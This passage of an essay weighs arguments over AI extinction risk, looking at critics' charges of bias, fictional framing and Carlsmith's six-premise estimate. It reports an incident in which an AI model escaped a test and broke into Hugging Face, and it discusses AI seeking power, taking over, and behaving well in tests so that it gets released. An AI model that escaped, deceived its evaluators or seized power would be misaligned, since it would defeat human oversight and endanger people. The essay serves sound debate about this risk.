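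Marcus notes that Coxon hadn't set out an argument for the risk of extinction, and Hubinger's post gave no calculation. Readers mostly had to decide whether to trust the two men, so many replies were about them and their industry. Some people called Coxon a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee. Marcus rejects this because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

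### "Science fictional storylines"

In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) compares the warnings to *The Terminator* and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marx says people in the tech industry have deluded themselves into thinking that "science fictional storylines" are close to coming true. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) likens Coxon's warning to the plot of a blockbuster and advises caution about it.

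Taken alone, the comparison is an absurdity reaction. Films have also depicted pandemics and asteroid impacts, which didn't make either event less likely. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an imaginary novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reviewer could fairly call the novel apocalyptic and naive, but estimating the annual probability of an impact requires studying astronomy.

The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander co-wrote. In the passage, an AI infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker then reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in five to one in three, which makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

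The comparison with Rubio is fair because it helps readers grasp how large Alexander's number is. The passage about drones is less useful because a story with that many details is almost certain to get some of them wrong. A reader can reject the story and still have no idea how likely extinction is across all routes.

Marcus also uses the language of ridicule, calling talk of extinction "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The science writer Philip Ball (2026) does the same in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. But all four writers also give reasons.

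### No plausible mechanism

Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human, and he has never seen anyone do this well. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds its explanation weak.

Ball has a similar complaint. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The incident is some evidence that AI can do harmful things its makers didn't want, but very weak evidence that it could kill eight billion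 people.

This is a proper argument, because killing everyone is much harder than killing many. The obvious reply is that a beginner at chess can't say how a grandmaster will win but should still expect to lose. Without some limit, though, people could use that reply to defend any claim about what a clever machine could do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) says he thinks people can't foresee every strategy open to a very capable AI, but shouldn't assume that it could do anything physically possible. He describes routes to power, such as hacking, money and automated factories, and what might block each one.

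The missing mechanism also matters less for existential catastrophe than for extinction. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI permanently taking power from humanity, which it could do largely peacefully, such as by selling useful services.

### Bad predictions and invented numbers

According to the standfirst to Ball's essay, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Yudkowsky, for example, once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. He calls this "complete gibberish" in his 2008 chapter.

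Sceptics have made bad predictions too. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) discusses several of Pinker's. In 2022 the language model GPT-3 failed a question about how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail such questions, but GPT-4 could answer them. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

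Each side has picked the other's worst mistakes, so neither list shows how often its opponents are right. Pinker's errors were also about AI's capabilities, not about catastrophe. They do weaken one of his main arguments, which Alexander quotes, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards and that any system will solve some problems and not others. If that made steady improvement unlikely, the models of the last few years should have disappointed more often. Pinker also argues that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, and those errors have no bearing on that argument.

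Ball objects that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical blog post by Robbins (2026), Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points". The phrase has some truth to it, because Carlsmith admits that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. But even the low end of that range is far higher than one in a million, and sceptics who say that the chance is practically zero usually haven't calculated it either.

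### Who profits from the warnings

The critics also say that doom is good for business, though they don't all mean the same thing:

- Marx says that the warnings conveniently make chatbots look more capable than they are and distract regulators from present harms. One such harm is the case of a Canadian school shooter who planned the attack with ChatGPT.
- Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but that alarm may still work as salesmanship. In a second essay, Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the whole story on the public.
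- Marcus accepts that at least some companies believe the warnings. His complaint is about the effect, since investors "toss in billions more" whenever somebody predicts the end of the world.

Marcus may well be right about the investors, but that doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. Neither does the distraction argument, because AI could help a murderer this year and also cause a catastrophe in ten years. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines also found no such distraction.

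Of the charges of bias, only the claim that the warnings are financially motivated gives a reason to doubt them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and he thinks the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

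If the founders of AI companies believed that AI could end the world before they started those companies, they can't have adopted the belief to protect their business. They could still be an unrepresentative group, even if they are sincere and have held the belief for decades, because people who think AI will be powerful enough to end the world are more likely to start an AI company than people who think it will be a slightly better search engine.

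### Fiction as the cause of both mistakes

Marx thinks that science fiction has made people too ready to believe in a robot takeover. Ball says that the AI industry exploits a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) introduces its subject by saying that such tales reveal more about people than about language models.

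Yudkowsky partly agrees. He bases his argument on experiments about *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. In one, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. He suggests that a whole film could influence people's judgments even more.

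But Yudkowsky also blames fiction for the opposite mistake. He thinks the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and novels, so they stop treating extinction as something that would kill their own families. He adds that films usually end with the world saved.

A single film could therefore push different parts of a judgment in different directions. Imagine someone whose evidence supports a 10% chance that AI will try to take over and a 50% chance that it succeeds if it tries, which makes 5% overall. After years of watching fictional robots rebel and lose, they overestimate the first chance at 20% and underestimate the second at 10%, so their overall estimate is only 2%.

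The anchoring experiments used numbers, not films, so they can't show which effect is larger. Studies of people who hear the risk discussed seriously can't show this either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that 89 people at a Harvard event raised their estimates by an average of six percentage points, and that people new to the subject changed theirs most. This suggests that many people's first reaction isn't fixed, but the participants had chosen to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

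*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a closer design. It randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: a vivid scenario set in the near future, one of two warnings by well-known computer scientists, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The texts differ in author, argument and style, so comparing readers' reactions wouldn't isolate the effect of sounding like science fiction. To do that, researchers could give everyone the same warning, tell half of them that it resembles a famous film, and ask everyone for a probability.

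Experimenters may have professional reasons to avoid such work. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, suggest that scientists are reluctant to run experiments about technology that doesn't exist yet because valid results are so hard to get. People's reactions to an imagined machine may be a poor guide to their reactions to a real one.

### The case that people judge the risk too low

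Yudkowsky's chapter is mostly a list of ways to misjudge global risks, several of which would lead people to underestimate the danger. One is that people have no past extinction to remember. He also cites research showing that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one does is 52%. Humanity could go extinct in many ways, including ways nobody has thought of, so people who consider one scenario at a time and dismiss each may underestimate the total risk.

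The same mistake can make reassurance too convincing. Someone might argue that AI is safe because of five independent safeguards, all of which have to work. If each has a 90% chance of working, the chance of safety is only 59%, yet the list of five may sound more reassuring than a shorter one.

People also demand stronger evidence for unwelcome conclusions, and hardly anyone wants to believe in extinction. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's idea that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it *compels* them to believe one they dislike.

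Researchers who worry about AI also point to biases that might affect its developers. People tend to overestimate their control over events that depend on chance. Software teams often persist with a failing approach because they have already put so much into it. People come to like things simply by being around them, so engineers who work with a model every day might start to feel that it's safe.

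All of this is plausible, but a list made by looking only for biases that conceal danger will leave out those that exaggerate it, so its length is little evidence of the net bias. Some of the listed biases are also weaker than they look, as the disputes about optimism show, and psychologists have measured few of them in judgments about extinction.

### The case that people judge it too high

The opposite list is shorter. It starts with the severity effect, which was small in the orchard experiments.

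Vivid stories could matter more. Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a forecasting congress around 1982. One group of professional analysts judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviets would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. *AI 2027* could have the same effect on its readers, because each new detail makes the story more convincing even though it also makes the whole story less likely.

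Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong.

He also points out that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are a heavily selected group. Such selection can inflate a whole field's estimates even if nobody in it is unusually fearful. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% risk but is hard to interpret, so that of 1,000 people who look into it, 900 estimate 1% and 100 estimate 11%. Their average is 2%, but if only the 100 with the higher estimate go to work on AI safety, everyone in the field will say 11% and will mostly hear that number from each other.

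The survey that Alexander cites is a partial answer, because its respondents had presented papers at AI conferences and needn't have entered the field out of worry. Selection can also work the other way, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it, which would leave the companies with calmer staff.

The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suggests a less respectable motive, the excitement of apocalypse. It may be thrilling to imagine yourself as John Connor, who fights the machines in *The Terminator*. Wennerberg thinks the researchers are sincere but finds their calm hard to understand, since most people who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction next year would be distraught. Their calm may explain why the warnings don't convince people, but it is poor evidence of what the researchers believe.

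### Six premises or one story

The way someone works out an estimate can also bias it. Carlsmith split his argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive to use | 40% |
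| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| It permanently takes power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

Carlsmith warns that splitting an argument into premises can push the final probability down. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result. If the evidence supports 99% for every premise but a cautious person gives each one only 90%, they will get 81% instead of 98% with two premises, and 35% instead of 90% with ten.

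People may also not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. When asked about the fifth premise, they may picture today's world instead of one in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so 5% is a lower bound on the risk implied by his numbers. He would have added a percentage point or two for this. By May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

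The reluctance to go above 90% can't have had much effect on most of his numbers, which are far from certainty. He says that using fewer premises has its own danger, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so the match isn't an independent check.

The analysts in the Poland experiment judged a story as a whole and overestimated its probability, but someone who multiplies many cautious estimates may underestimate it. Researchers could test whether the number of steps matters by asking randomly chosen groups to estimate the risk in one step, in three or in ten. If the average answer fell as the number of steps rose, the method would be affecting the result, though the experiment wouldn't show which answer was right.

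### What a charge of bias can prove

Explaining why someone believes a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the *genetic fallacy*. But the explanation can be a reason to give that person's word less weight.

Suppose a listener gives extinction from AI a 5% chance, then hears a safety researcher put it above 10%. The listener thinks a researcher would say this 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the statement should triple the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, raising the probability to about 14%. The listener then learns that the researcher's employer profits from such warnings, and decides that the researcher would have said it 55% of the time even without any danger. The statement now multiplies the original odds by only 1.09, which raises the probability from 5% to 5.4%.

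The charge of bias has removed nearly all the weight of the researcher's warning, but the listener's estimate is still slightly above 5%. To go below 5%, the listener would need evidence against the danger itself, or a reason to think that researchers give such warnings *more* often when there is no danger.

An argument doesn't lose weight because of its author's friendships. Carlsmith argues, for example, that an AI might behave well in tests because it wants its makers to release it, and readers can examine that argument without knowing who his friends are. His friends may have influenced which objections he thought of, so readers should look for any he missed.

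Most people can't judge the technical arguments and have to rely on somebody's word, so charges of bias matter more to them. Ball is right to object when journalists assume that the people who make AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. But he goes too far when he says the real counter-argument is about the framing and not the probabilities. If the evidence supported a 10% chance of extinction, that would be an emergency however badly the industry had framed it.

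Each side can also accuse the other of bias just as easily. Hubinger works for a company that may gain from sounding powerful, but he also has reasons to think well of his employer. Pinker has a position to defend, having expressed scepticism about AI doom in a 2018 book. Yudkowsky warns that any true idea a person finds uncomfortable will seem to fit some known psychological error. He describes experiments by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning, because they knew more that they could use to argue against facts they disliked. Learning about biases could have the same effect. He therefore advises critics to show that their opponents have the facts wrong before explaining why, since he thinks the psychology doesn't matter if there are no factual errors.

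Critics who want to rely on psychology need to say how large the biases are. Among the forecasters who looked for shared questions, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 200. The severity effect in the first orchard experiment multiplied the odds by about 1.2. It would take about 29 independent biases of that size, all acting in the same direction, to explain the whole difference.
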